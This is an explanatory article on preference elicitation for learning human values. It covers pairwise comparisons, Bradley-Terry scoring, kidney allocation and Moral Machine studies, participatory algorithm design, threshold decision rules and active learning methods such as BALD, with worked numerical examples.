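# Preference elicitation methods for learning human values: what each can learn and what it assumes

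## What is preference elicitation for human values, and what does every method assume?

Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions to learn what they prefer. Marketers use it to predict what customers will buy, and health researchers use it to fit care to patients' wishes. Since about 2016, computer scientists have also applied it to moral questions, hoping to build systems that act on people's values without anyone having to write those values as rules.

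Suppose one donor kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Either would gain 25 years of life from the transplant. Who should get the kidney? *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this question from a study of kidney allocation. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar survey by the Moral AI group at Duke University, which told people before they answered that the patient they passed over would probably stay on dialysis and die within a year.

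In this example, the person answering is the respondent, and the question is a query. Each recorded attribute of a patient, such as years of waiting, is a feature. A query that asks which of two options is better is a pairwise comparison, and it is a forced choice if the respondent is not allowed to answer "neither", "equal" or "cannot decide".

A learner can infer little from one answer, so it collects many, fits a model that reproduces them, and uses the model to rank patients whom no respondent compared. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, carried out this whole process with answers from 289 people, and the resulting algorithm broke ties between patients in a simulated kidney exchange. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, divided a similar process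 into four steps for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed: collect comparisons, learn a model of each voter, merge the models into one, and, when a dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the preferences the merged model predicts. People take part only in the first step, and the other three use their answers to infer a decision about a case that probably none of them saw.

### From answers to scores

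Most methods assume that a respondent's choices follow a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options score higher. In symbols, the respondent prefers a to b exactly when u(a) is greater than u(b). Keswani and colleagues point out that this assumption does not presuppose utilitarian ethics, since someone who ranks patients by their past misbehaviour also has a utility function.

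In the most common form, which is linear, an option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the weights for the kidney query are 0.3 points for each year of waiting, 0.4 for each elderly dependent and 0.05 for each weekly hour of work. Patient A scores 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.2, and Patient B scores 0.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 1.8. The 25 years of life add the same amount to both scores, so they don't affect A's lead of 1.4.

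Taken literally, this respondent would choose A every time. Real people vary, and a random utility model allows for that by adding a chance component to each option's score. The respondent picks whichever option comes out higher at that moment. Noothigattu and colleagues describe two standard versions. One draws the chance component from the normal bell curve, the other from a skewed curve named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. With two options on offer, the Gumbel version reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

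P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

P(a over b) is the probability that the respondent chooses a over b. u(a) and u(b) are the two scores, and exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the power is zero, exp gives 1, and the probability is one half. Patient A's lead of 1.4 gives a probability of about 0.80. The probability approaches 1 as the lead grows and 0 as it becomes more negative. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every patient's score doesn't change it.

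Fitting the model means estimating the scores from observed choices. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 survey participants for each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, while b beats c 58 times. They write the model as p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)), which is the same formula with p standing for exp(u). The best-fitting values of p are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64, 71 and 59 wins. These differ slightly from the observed counts because two free numbers have to account for three percentages. With eight patients, there are seven free numbers for 28 percentages, so the model can fit well only if people's choices are consistent with scores on a single scale. The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain that when the scores are linear in the options' features, fitting the model becomes logistic regression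 on the differences between the two options' features. The same formula underlies much chatbot training, where a and b are two answers to a user's prompt.

Fitted scores don't necessarily show how much more people value one patient than another. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, other things equal, it does not follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues regard this reading as the main weakness of the kidney study, which used its scores as weights. Freedman and colleagues also doubted that the sizes of the gaps between scores were meaningful, but in their simulations, who got a kidney depended almost entirely on the order of the scores. That finding holds when the scores are used to break ties, but a system that had to weigh two patients against three would need meaningful sizes too. Pooled scores largely measure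 agreement, so a mild preference that everybody shares produces a wide gap, while strong preferences that split people evenly produce none.

### From apartments and films to patients

The idea of scoring options feature by feature came from decision analysis, a discipline that helps people make complicated choices. Chen and Pu (2004), in *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods*, a technical report from the Swiss university EPFL, trace it to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook. In that tradition, an analyst interviews the decision maker at length. Chen and Pu adapt the interview to someone choosing an apartment by its size and its walking distance from work. Near the end, the analyst asks how short the walk to a 10-square-metre apartment would have to be to make it as good as a 30-square-metre one an hour away. The imagined answer is "I would say about 20, but I feel awfully woozy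 about that." From this reply, the analyst calculates weights of 0.61 for distance and 0.39 for size, which don't reflect the person's uncertainty.

Interviews of this kind need at least 5n − 1 questions for n features, or 49 questions for ten. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the late 1970s, instead uses pairwise comparisons on a scale up to 9 and derives the weights from the resulting table of ratios. Because both methods are laborious, designers of shopping and travel websites looked for shortcuts. The survey describes two that researchers later applied to moral questions.

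One shortcut is additive independence, the assumption that each feature contributes a separate amount to the total. It fails whenever features interact. For example, a diner who wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup has no fixed score for red wine. The other shortcut uses the preferences of similar people to fill gaps in what a system knows about one person. The film recommender MovieLens grouped users by their ratings and predicted what each would think of films they had not seen. Chen and Pu had reservations about a similar method, which gives a new user a ready-made preference model from earlier users. People often construct their preferences while answering questions, and a borrowed model cuts that process short.

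Moral applications followed in the 2010s. Freedman and colleagues ran their kidney surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. In the same period, visitors to a website called Moral Machine were choosing whom a self-driving car should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues trained their system on more than 18 million of these comparisons from 1.3 million people.

Official bodies adopted similar tools. The US transplant network has been replacing its fixed categories of patients with a points score that combines weighted features. The score for lungs took effect on 9 March 2023, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. UNOS's *New policy to allocate donor lungs takes effect* reports that nearly 200 people had taken part in an exercise on which factors should count most. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that organs then went to patients out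 of the listed order more often, a rise correlated with the new policy, and that the network's board made emergency changes. The network ran a larger exercise for kidneys in 2022, but work on that score stopped in July 2025, according to OPTN's *Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2025).

### Tastes, moral preferences and values

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. When someone clicks on the option they prefer, the same click can express a taste, a moral preference or a value. Liking short answers from a chatbot is a taste. A moral preference, in Keswani and colleagues' account, is a person's view of the right thing to do when the action could seriously harm others. A value is a consideration that someone treats as important in itself, such as equal treatment, and it may support many particular judgments.

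Researchers do not use the words "value" and "preference" consistently. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow, when articles gave one at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", which makes the two nearly the same. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) distinguishes them and places them in a hierarchy. It objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to produce outputs that score well under a model of human comparisons, treats a deep commitment and a passing liking the same way. The practice assumes that preferences represent values well enough, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists this among the core assumptions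 of what it calls, after Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the "preferentist" approach.

The distinction between tastes and moral judgments matters when a method developed for recommending films is used to choose between patients. Someone who follows a bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but learns that the prediction was wrong and can correct it with a new rating. A respondent to a survey about who should receive a kidney never meets the patients, so no later experience corrects the answer, and a mistake harms other people. Most respondents also have no experience of allocating kidneys, though they have watched hundreds of films. And a film service can give every user a different list, whereas a kidney can go to only one patient, even when respondents disagree. Methods built for tastes may still work on moral questions, but without most of the checks that kept their errors minor and easy to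 find.

### What the methods take for granted

No method can avoid assumptions altogether. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives if the learner assumes only that respondents never object to more of a good thing. Assuming a linear utility function reduces the task to a few dozen questions, but it fixes the shape of people's values in advance. Such assumptions fall into three groups, concerning the respondents, the questions and the way answers are combined.

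Preference elicitation methods usually assume that respondents already have a stable view and can report it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) rejects the first part, arguing that interaction partly creates the preferences it seems to reveal. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested stability by repeating queries about kidney patients to the same respondents, some of whom changed their answers. Their values may not have changed, since Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that people hold fairly steady values but apply them inconsistently. Reporting a view is a separate problem. In the invented example above, raising the weight on working hours from 0.05 to 0.12 gives both patients 3.9 points, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either, just as it would for two identical patients. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise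 Comparisons*, distinguish conflict, where there are strong reasons on both sides, from indifference, where there is no strong reason on either. One participant in the 2022 kidney exercise chose an urgent patient over one who was very hard to match, and added "this one is so hard". Larkin (2022) printed the remark in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, but the numerical rating could not record it.

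Questions have to include the features that matter to the person answering. Another participant wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had contributed to the medical emergency, which the query left out. A learner that lacks such a feature may attribute its influence to a correlated one. Adding features does not always help, because some concerns are about the whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants harm not to fall disproportionately on protected groups. That person's choice between two patients depends on what happens in all the other cases, which a query about one pair does not include.

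Zilberstein and colleagues instead ask respondents to compare overall results of a heart transplant system, such as survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. An algorithm then searches for the allocation policy that best delivers the preferred mix. About 40 queries per person were enough. Judged by the participants' combined preferences, the resulting policy achieved 95% of what was possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Because success was measured against the elicited preferences, these percentages show that the optimisation works but cannot show that the preferences were right. Respondents must also judge trade-offs between system-wide results, which few of them will ever have had to consider.

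Combining people's answers requires deciding whose answers count and how to merge them into one decision. *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) argues that designers have to make these choices because society has no single aggregate ethical view to measure. The choices can be hard to spot, as when Freedman and colleagues pooled every respondent's comparisons into one set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that pooling assumes people largely agree, although the survey answers varied widely. In the 2022 kidney exercise, 65% of the 431 participants were professionals at transplant hospitals and 10% were patients. Larkin warned that the overall ratings leaned towards the professionals' preferences, and published a second set that gave six groups equal weight. In that set, the general public, about 1% of the participants,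 counted for as much as all the transplant hospital professionals combined.

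## How are moral priorities learned from choices between two cases?

Researchers have to work out each person's moral views before they can combine them. With pairwise comparisons, they start by choosing the features that describe each case and end by fitting weights to one person's answers.

Designers make moral decisions before anyone answers, when they choose which features describe each case, because a feature they leave out cannot receive a weight. The Moral Machine website described each outcome of a car accident with 22 features. One recorded whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, another recorded whether they were crossing legally, and the other 20 each counted one type of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors or dogs. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that people may object to using gender or profession to decide who lives, and that the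 list leaves out probabilities and degrees of harm.

Freedman and colleagues let the public propose the features. They asked 100 people to list four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty responses favoured considering age and ten opposed it, although the instructions had used age as their example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Only 18 responses favoured considering dependents, so the researchers left them out. They warn that an open question mostly captures what comes to mind, so more people might have accepted a patient's criminal record as relevant, for instance, if asked about it directly.

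### From choices to weights

Take the kidney query from Keswani and colleagues again, with Patient A's three elderly dependents, five years of waiting and 10 weekly hours of work against Patient B's none, one and 30. Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.3 for each dependent, 0.1 for each year of waiting and 0.02 for each weekly hour of work. A's lead is then:

0.3 × (3 − 0) + 0.1 × (5 − 1) + 0.02 × (10 − 30) = 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.9

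Waiting time and working hours cancel out, so A's lead of 0.9 comes entirely from the dependents. The Bradley-Terry model converts this lead into a 71% chance that the respondent chooses A.

The method is practical because a query takes seconds to answer and the fitted model predicts choices between patients whom nobody has compared. People can also inspect the model's weights. In this example, one dependent counts as much as three years of waiting or 15 hours of work a week, and a respondent who finds that absurd can object.

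A learner has to estimate the weights from the respondent's answers. Suppose the same respondent also compares Patient C, who has no dependents, six years of waiting and 30 hours of work, with Patient D, who has two dependents, two years and 10 hours. The weights above give C a lead of 0.2, so they predict C with a probability of 55%. But the respondent, who earlier picked A, now picks D. Under these weights, the probability of that pair of answers is 0.71 × 0.45, or 0.32. Raising the weight on dependents to 0.5 makes A 82% likely and D 55% likely, which raises the product to 0.45, so the higher weight fits the answers better. Maximum likelihood estimation keeps adjusting the weights in this way until no change makes the observed answers more probable.

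Noothigattu and colleagues did this separately for each Moral Machine voter, using the version of the model with a normal bell curve. In that version a lead of 0.9 means an 82% chance, so weights from the two versions are not on the same scale. For each voter they maximised

log Φ(β · (x₁ − z₁)) + log Φ(β · (x₂ − z₂)) + …

Here β is the voter's list of weights, x is the outcome the voter chose in each comparison, z is the one the voter rejected, and Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Because scores are linear in the features, this sum has no false peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can fit a model quickly, which matters with 1,303,778 voters.

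The dataset's 18,254,285 comparisons average only about 14 per voter, roughly one session on the website. Each voter's model had 23 weights, one for each of the 22 features and one for the total number of characters. When there are fewer answers than weights, a learner can generally find weights that reproduce every answer, even if the voter clicked at random. A good fit to 14 answers is therefore weak evidence that the model has captured that voter's priorities.

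To find out how many answers are enough, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters whose true weights they knew, with ten features and five options in each dilemma. The learned models led to the same group decision as the true weights in 84.3% of test cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4% after 100. Doubling the number of features lowered these figures to 74.6% and 88.2%. With ten features, doubling the number of voters raised the 30-comparison figure to 89.3%, presumably because errors in individual models partly cancelled out. These tests therefore measure the accuracy of group decisions more than how well a model represents one person.

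The researchers could not repeat this test on the real voters because nobody knows their true weights. They averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one. To address the shortage of answers, they point to a method from Kim and colleagues, which assumes that all voters' weights come from a common distribution and so uses everyone's answers to help fit each model. This improved predictions of individual choices, but a model fitted this way partly reflects what other people think.

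### Eight kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues avoided the shortage by asking about very few cases, using three features with two values each. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of the 289 respondents, recruited online, judged every pair, making 8,092 comparisons in total. Respondents took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per comparison, and earned a dollar each.

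Respondents chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. Drinking counted against patients more than cancer did. Of the 70-year-old patients, respondents chose the light drinker with cancer in 36.3% of comparisons and the heavy drinker without cancer in 23.6%.

In the pooled scores, the most popular patient got 1, the runner-up 0.236 and the least popular 0.003. Noothigattu and colleagues' objection that such numbers don't measure social benefit applies here. The survey also could not have measured social benefit, because every question asked respondents to choose between one patient and one other.

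For this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of transplants possible in a pool of patients and donors, then picks the highest-scoring plan that achieves it. In simulations covering five years, the program matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, however, it matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular, so being ranked last can greatly reduce a patient's chance of a match even when the ranking only breaks ties. Almost all of the effect fell on patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. A rerun with evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993 showed that little besides the order of the scores mattered.

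### Letting people check their own models

*WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes a year spent designing an algorithm to choose who receives food from 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. The organisation collects surplus food from shops and dining services, and volunteers drive it to shelters and food pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and as a result 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The 23 participants in the design were staff, volunteers, donors and representatives of recipient organisations. Unlike visitors to Moral Machine, they saw the weights that researchers inferred from their choices.

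The researchers drew eight features from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate among a recipient's clients and the weeks since it last received a donation. They left out each organisation's type and address, which might have hinted at its clients' race, age or gender. In the first session, participants thought aloud while answering 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the features to each person's answers. In the second, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

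Participants then judged the models themselves, a check that most studies of this kind omit. Each participant first answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then presented the learned model and the handwritten one as "Model X" and "Model Y", with graphs of the points each assigned, and went through every case where the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own handwritten rules. Among the 14 with complete figures, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%.

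This comparison is somewhat biased towards the learned models, because the test used the same kind of query that had trained them, and because many participants had built their learned model last, so it reflected their latest thinking. The learned models also failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance, while the same volunteer's handwritten rules were right 80% of the time.

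The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules over a learned model, even though the rules predicted 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He trusted principles more than anyone's reactions to individual cases, including his own. If he is right, a model that perfectly matches his answers will also repeat his mistakes.

People changed their views as they moved between comparing pairs and writing rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing rules that size should not matter. A staff member emphasised travel time in her comparisons, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations, but emphasised poverty and income in her written rules. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons, judging that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Either model alone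 would have given a misleading picture of her priorities.

Lee and colleagues then used the participants' models to vote on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all. The index was 42 under the algorithm and 68 under the staff's actual decisions. The median journey also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results come from a simulation, and in the system the researchers built, a human dispatcher still makes the final choice.

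### Do people add up points?

Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but weighted sums predicted participants' answers best. That may only mean that a hundred or so answers are too few to train more flexible models. When participants wrote their own rules, they often awarded points in steps, and some objected that the models learned from their answers kept adding points as organisations grew larger.

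Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) found similar steps when they interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney patients for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained their choices in three comparisons. Ten used thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a straight line cannot represent. Several cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One compared one child losing a parent with two and said "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others had heard that patients on dialysis typically live five to ten years, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range.

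A model that multiplies the number of dependents by a weight cannot represent the view that it matters only whether someone has any dependents. If the first dependent adds 0.3 points, so does the second. A designer who knows about this threshold can solve the problem by recording dependents as yes or no, but thresholds differ from person to person, and many people don't have one.

Some participants ranked the features and let the most important one decide. The strict form of this is a lexicographic rule, which considers a feature only when the patients are tied on every more important one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* uses one such rule as a benchmark. That rule gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents, and breaks ties first by less history of drinking, then by less criminal history, and then by more years of life gained.

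A weighted sum can imitate such a rule if the weights fall steeply enough. With three features measured in whole numbers from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 work, because the second and third features together contribute at most 99 points. The fitted weights would predict every choice correctly, but a reader could wrongly infer from them that the respondent was trading one feature off against another.

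One participant's rule is harder to imitate. This person put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were "close". Suppose that close means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 0 |
| F | 16 | 1 |
| G | 12 | 2 |

E and F are close in years of life, so F wins on dependents. F and G are also close, so G wins on dependents. But E and G are eight years apart, so E wins on years of life. No utility function can reproduce this circle of choices, since F would have to score higher than E, G higher than F, and E higher than G. Each interview covered only three pairs of patients, so the interviews could not show whether anyone actually chooses in circles. But seven of the 20 participants disregarded small differences in features they otherwise considered relevant, and rules of that kind can produce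 circles.

The interviews also provide evidence for weighted sums. When Keswani and colleagues described five strategies, including following one's gut and applying if-then rules, many participants said that weighing the features and adding up the results matched their thinking best. None of them could give exact weights, though they could say which features mattered more. Some described the policy they would recommend rather than how they had decided. The researchers chose two of the three comparisons because earlier respondents had often changed their answers to them, so participants may have used shortcuts more often than they would in easier cases.

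### Models with room for thresholds

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for learning each person's shortcuts from their choices alone. The model first applies an "editing rule" to each feature, which converts its value into points. The rule can be a straight line, a step, a curve that flattens out, or zero for a feature the person ignores. It can also depend on another feature. For example, years of life might count only for patients without dependents. The model then adds up each patient's points and converts the difference between the two totals into the probability that the person chooses one patient over the other, as Bradley-Terry does. An ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which every editing rule is a straight line.

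The researchers tested the model on answers from 55 people in two earlier kidney surveys, and on five simulated decision makers built from the shortcuts described in the interviews. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. They used logistic regression for the weighted sum.

| Average accuracy | First survey (15 people) | Second survey (40 people) | Simulated decision makers |
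|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was expected to do better on simulated decision makers, because the researchers gave these decision makers the kind of thresholds the model was designed to find. On real people, it did about as well as the weighted sum. If thresholds are as common as the interviews suggest, they seldom changed the predicted choice in these surveys.

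The two models can still describe the same person differently. For one participant in the first survey, the weighted sum indicated that dependents and drinking mattered a lot and past crimes hardly at all. The two-stage model indicated the same, but also that a first dependent counted for far more than a second, and that extra years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs. The two-stage model's more detailed description may well be right, but these choices are only slight evidence for it over the simpler one.

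The two-stage model scores each patient separately, so it cannot represent a rule that depends on how far apart the two patients are, such as ignoring a feature when the patients differ only slightly on it. Cousins and colleagues derive their model from a few basic assumptions about choice, including that the probabilities of choosing F over E and G over F determine the probability of choosing G over E. Someone who tends to choose F over E, G over F, and E over G violates this assumption.

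Two models can be equally accurate on a survey and still make different predictions about other cases. Suppose a survey describes patients with at most two dependents, and the system is later used for a patient with six. A model that gives each dependent 0.3 points would count the six as much as 18 years on the waiting list, even if the respondent cares only whether a patient has any dependents and would count six the same as one. The survey's accuracy figures don't reflect this error because the survey never included such a patient. Respondents would have a chance to catch it if they were shown what their models would do in unusual cases, much as Lee and colleagues showed participants where their two models disagreed.

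## Can choosing each question adaptively reduce the number of answers needed?

Freedman and colleagues could ask every respondent about every pair because they had only eight possible patients. With more features, there are far too many pairs to do this, and random comparisons, like those in the food donation study, waste many answers on choices the learner could already predict. Active learning uses earlier answers to choose each new query so that the learner gains as much information as possible. According to Stanford's course slides, this could cut the cost of collecting answers by 80%. Whether it could save nearly as much on moral questions depends on how people answer them.

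### Narrowing the range of possible weights

Suppose a respondent cares only about dependents and waiting time, and we want to find how many years of waiting one dependent is worth to them, starting with a range of 0 to 10. The first question is a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with none who has waited five years longer. If the respondent picks the patient with the dependent, a dependent must be worth more than five years, which eliminates half the range. The next question then uses a difference in waiting time of 7.5 years.

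Active methods all repeat this loop. The learner starts with a range of possible weights, picks the most informative query, records the answer and updates the range, until the range is narrow enough or the respondent has answered enough queries. In this example, five answers narrow the range to about 0.3 years. If the learner picked the difference in waiting time at random, it would need about 62 answers to bring the average range down to that width, because most queries would fall outside the remaining range, where the answer is already certain.

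With several features, the learner has to narrow down a weight for each one. The version space is the set of all weights that are consistent with every answer so far, and version-space selection looks for a query that will cut it roughly in half. In their 2024 study of active learning, Keswani and colleagues used a common shortcut. Their program fitted one set of weights to the answers so far, drew 1,000 random comparisons, and picked the one in which the two patients' scores were closest.

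In its strict form, this approach cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the respondent values a dependent at six years but answers the first question incorrectly, the range becomes 0 to 5, and the estimate ends up just below 5 even if every later answer is accurate. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes a remedy that Bertsimas and O'Hair proposed in 2013, which lets the learner treat a limited number of past answers as errors.

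### How much an answer is expected to reveal

Bayesian methods give every possible set of weights a probability and adjust it after each answer. A mistaken answer makes the true weights look less likely but doesn't rule them out. These methods often choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty expected from the answer, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

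Suppose the learner is considering two equally likely hypotheses: the respondent cares mainly about dependents, or mainly about waiting time. It can ask one of two queries. In the clear query, Patient A has three dependents and Patient B has waited much longer, so the respondent would answer "A" with probability 0.9 under the dependents hypothesis and 0.1 under the waiting hypothesis. In the close query, the patients are nearly alike, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The expected information gain is

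H(answer) − average of H(answer) under each hypothesis

Here H measures how unpredictable an answer is. For an answer with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The two queries yield:

- Clear query: H(0.5) − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits
- Close query: H(0.55) − ½ × [H(0.6) + H(0.5)] = 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits

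After the clear query, the learner is 90% confident in one of the hypotheses, whichever answer it gets. After the close query, it is at most 56% confident. Yet the two answers are almost equally hard to predict, since the overall chance of "A" is 50% for the clear query and 55% for the close one. A rule that selected queries only for unpredictable answers would rate the two about the same. The close query's answer is unpredictable because the respondent could plausibly choose either option, and learning it does little to reduce the learner's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

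Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) applies this calculation to many possible sets of weights. It selects the comparison for which each set predicts an answer confidently but the predictions differ most. It also avoids repetition, since once the respondent answers "A" to the clear query, asking it again would add only 0.21 bits, and a query about other features is likely to be more useful. These figures depend on the assumed probabilities. If real respondents in the dependents group would choose A only 60% of the time, the learner will overestimate what it has learned.

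### How many false alarms is one missed cancer worth?

Halving a range works especially well when a single number describes a person's priorities. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) used it in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* to learn how a doctor weighs missed cancers against false alarms. They call the task metric elicitation because it produces a metric, or score, for judging classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories).

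Suppose a program estimates each patient's probability of cancer and flags everyone above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but alarms more healthy people. If the doctor gives a weight of 1 − a to each cancer caught and a weight of a to each healthy patient cleared, then flagging a patient whose probability of cancer is p has an expected value of (1 − a) × p, and clearing that patient has an expected value of a × (1 − p). Flagging is better exactly when p is greater than a, so the best threshold is a. A learner that finds the doctor's preferred threshold has therefore found the weights.

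The search works because results get steadily better, by the doctor's standards, up to the best threshold and steadily worse beyond it. The learner takes five evenly spaced thresholds and asks the doctor to compare the results of each neighbouring pair. These four answers show where the improvement stops, so the learner can discard half the range. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrow the threshold to a range of about 0.03, and each further halving takes only four more. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of queries cannot grow more slowly than this as the required precision increases. Their guarantee assumes that doctors make mistakes only when two classifiers are nearly equally good. They tested the method on simulated answers.

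Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, 2022) then tried it on ten people in their twenties, using charts of each program's results for 100 patients. In the learned scores, catching a cancer counted between 1.8 and 31 times as much as clearing a healthy patient. The scores agreed with 73% to 100% of each person's answers to 15 further random comparisons. The study had no baseline, and a rule that always favoured the program that caught more cancers might have done nearly as well.

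All ten participants knew which error they considered worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. Ali and colleagues count this in favour of comparisons, which don't require anyone to state a number. The participants may also have had no precise ratio in mind, and the search may have produced one because it always ends with a number.

### A test on COVID-19 patient priority

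*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) compared adaptive and random queries on a moral question. The study asked 193 online workers to imagine working at a hospital in May 2020 and helping to decide who should get scarce critical-care beds. They chose among 25 policies simulated from UK data. For each policy, they saw 14 numbers, including life-years saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed.

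Each respondent answered ten adaptive queries and ten random ones. Half did the adaptive set first, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the sets to reduce any influence of one on the other. The program then used each set of answers to recommend a policy, and the respondent chose between the two recommendations.

After any set of answers, many weights remain possible, and a recommended policy might score badly under some of them. The adaptive method chose queries to improve that worst case, rather than to maximise information about the weights. It picked the query expected to improve the worst case most, even if the respondent gave the least helpful answer. It also tolerated inconsistency between answers, up to a fixed total.

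Thirty-eight people were indifferent between the recommendations, in some cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the recommendation based on adaptive queries and 61 the one based on random queries, a lead of 21 percentage points. This is good evidence that ten adaptively chosen questions can lead to better recommendations than ten random ones. Careless final answers would, if anything, have reduced this lead. But respondents averaged only 6.5 minutes on the whole questionnaire, so their final choices were quick reactions to a table of figures. Doctors who studied the policies might have chosen differently.

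Johnston and colleagues' design also shows that a learner need not know every weight precisely, because a query that distinguishes two possible weights is unnecessary if both lead to the same policy. Newer methods build on the same idea. *VISTA* (2026) selects survey questions by how much they should reveal about a person's answers to other questions, and asks some people fewer questions than others. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) selects comparisons for clinicians to improve the treatment policy their answers will determine.

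### When respondents don't fit the model

Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents to find out when adaptive queries stop helping. Each respondent made up to 50 comparisons between patients described by 3 to 15 features. The researchers then measured how often the learned weights predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random queries with two adaptive methods, version-space selection and BALD, averaging over 50 respondents in each condition. All three methods fitted linear weights in the same way, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of queries.

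| Simulated respondent | Adaptive compared with random queries |
|---|---|
| Fixed linear weights, no mistakes | Both adaptive methods better |
| Weights change once, 5 features | BALD often regains its lead |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Both similar or worse |
| If-then rules, few features | Both similar or worse |
| If-then rules, many features | BALD slightly better after 30 answers |
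| A few features interact | Both can be better after 30 answers |
| Many relevant features missing | Little difference |
| Mistakes mainly on close calls | BALD better, version-space selection only if noise is low |
| Weights vary from answer to answer | Little difference in most cases |

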